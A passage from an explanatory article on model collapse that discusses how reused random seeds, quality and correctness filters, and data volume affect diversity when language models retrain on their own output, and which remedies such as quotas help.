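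The closest experiment is *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), which trained base models on their own output but had no chat models for comparison. Each model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations. A fresh copy of the base model then trained on them. After three generations, at least 98% of four-word sequences were still unique for each of the seven models in the main comparison.

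That result required a separate random-number seed for each request, which determines the random draws a program uses to pick tokens. When Liu and Han used one seed for every request and reused it in each generation, the same draws kept favoring the same phrases, and only 4.5% to 38% of four-word sequences were unique by the third generation. They found signs of a similar mistake in data from one published experiment on model collapse, where three quarters of the texts in one round appeared 54 to 60 times each. Some reports of very fast collapse may therefore reflect a software setting, though Liu and Han checked only that experiment.

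Base models still degraded in other ways. Three of the eight models tested became incoherent within three generations, even with separate seeds, and ended up writing word lists, strings of symbols or text that switched between languages. The share of unique sequences stayed high because nonsense rarely repeats. The models also received human-written openings in every generation, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether base models would keep covering rare topics on their own.

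### How filtering can narrow the data

It makes sense to filter incoherent text and wrong answers out of each generation's output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that, in linear regression, filtering can make the next model better than the last. Whether it does depends on how biased and strict the filter is and how much synthetic data there is.

Filtering for quality can easily favor typical text. In one version of their story experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the 20% of stories that a classifier rated least grammatically acceptable, and diversity fell considerably faster than without the filter.

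Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that keeping only the synthetic data most similar to a fixed target can cause collapse even when all earlier data is kept. Their example is a hospital that keeps only synthetic records resembling those of its own patients. The records may all be realistic, but the filter removes those describing kinds of patients the hospital rarely treats. In their mathematical model, each generation fits a normal distribution to all the data so far, generates new items and adds only those closest to the target. The mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero.

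A simple case shows how fast this happens. Suppose that the data already centers on the target and the filter keeps the closest half of the new items. Those items have a fraction $b \approx 0.14$ of the variance of the unfiltered ones. If each generation adds as many items as there were originally, the variance of the whole collection after generation $t$ is

$$V_t = \frac{t\,V_{t-1} + b\,V_{t-1}}{t+1} = V_{t-1}\left(1-\frac{1-b}{t+1}\right).$$

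About 14% of the original variance remains after ten generations and about 2% after a hundred. With replacement, only 2% would remain after two generations. Qiao and colleagues propose combining reference data from several institutions without sharing the raw records. This reduced the loss of diversity in their tests.

Filters that check only correctness can have a similar effect, because models make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of problem. In the earlier example, a filter passed 30% of calendar problems and 90% of the rest, which cut the calendar share from 4% to 1.4%. If those are the rates of correct solutions and they stay constant, and each student generates problems in the same proportions as its training data, two more rounds cut the share to 0.46% and then 0.15%. The success rate on calendar problems may also fall, since each student trains on fewer of them.

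Increasing the amount of data each round may help. *Spend Wisely* (2025) repeatedly retrained a model on its own output, filtered by a reward model. Performance improved and then declined when the amount of data per round was constant, but mostly kept improving when the amount grew. Even with growing amounts, performance declined in some very long runs.

A more direct remedy is to set a quota for each kind of problem and keep generating until enough correct examples pass. In the calendar example, each accepted calendar problem takes three times as many attempts as an accepted problem of another kind, and calendar problems keep their 4% share. This works only for kinds that have a quota and that the model sometimes solves. If the model never solves a kind, a stronger model can supply the solutions, as GPT-5-mini did for Luo and colleagues, so that hard problems stay in the dataset with correct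 answers.
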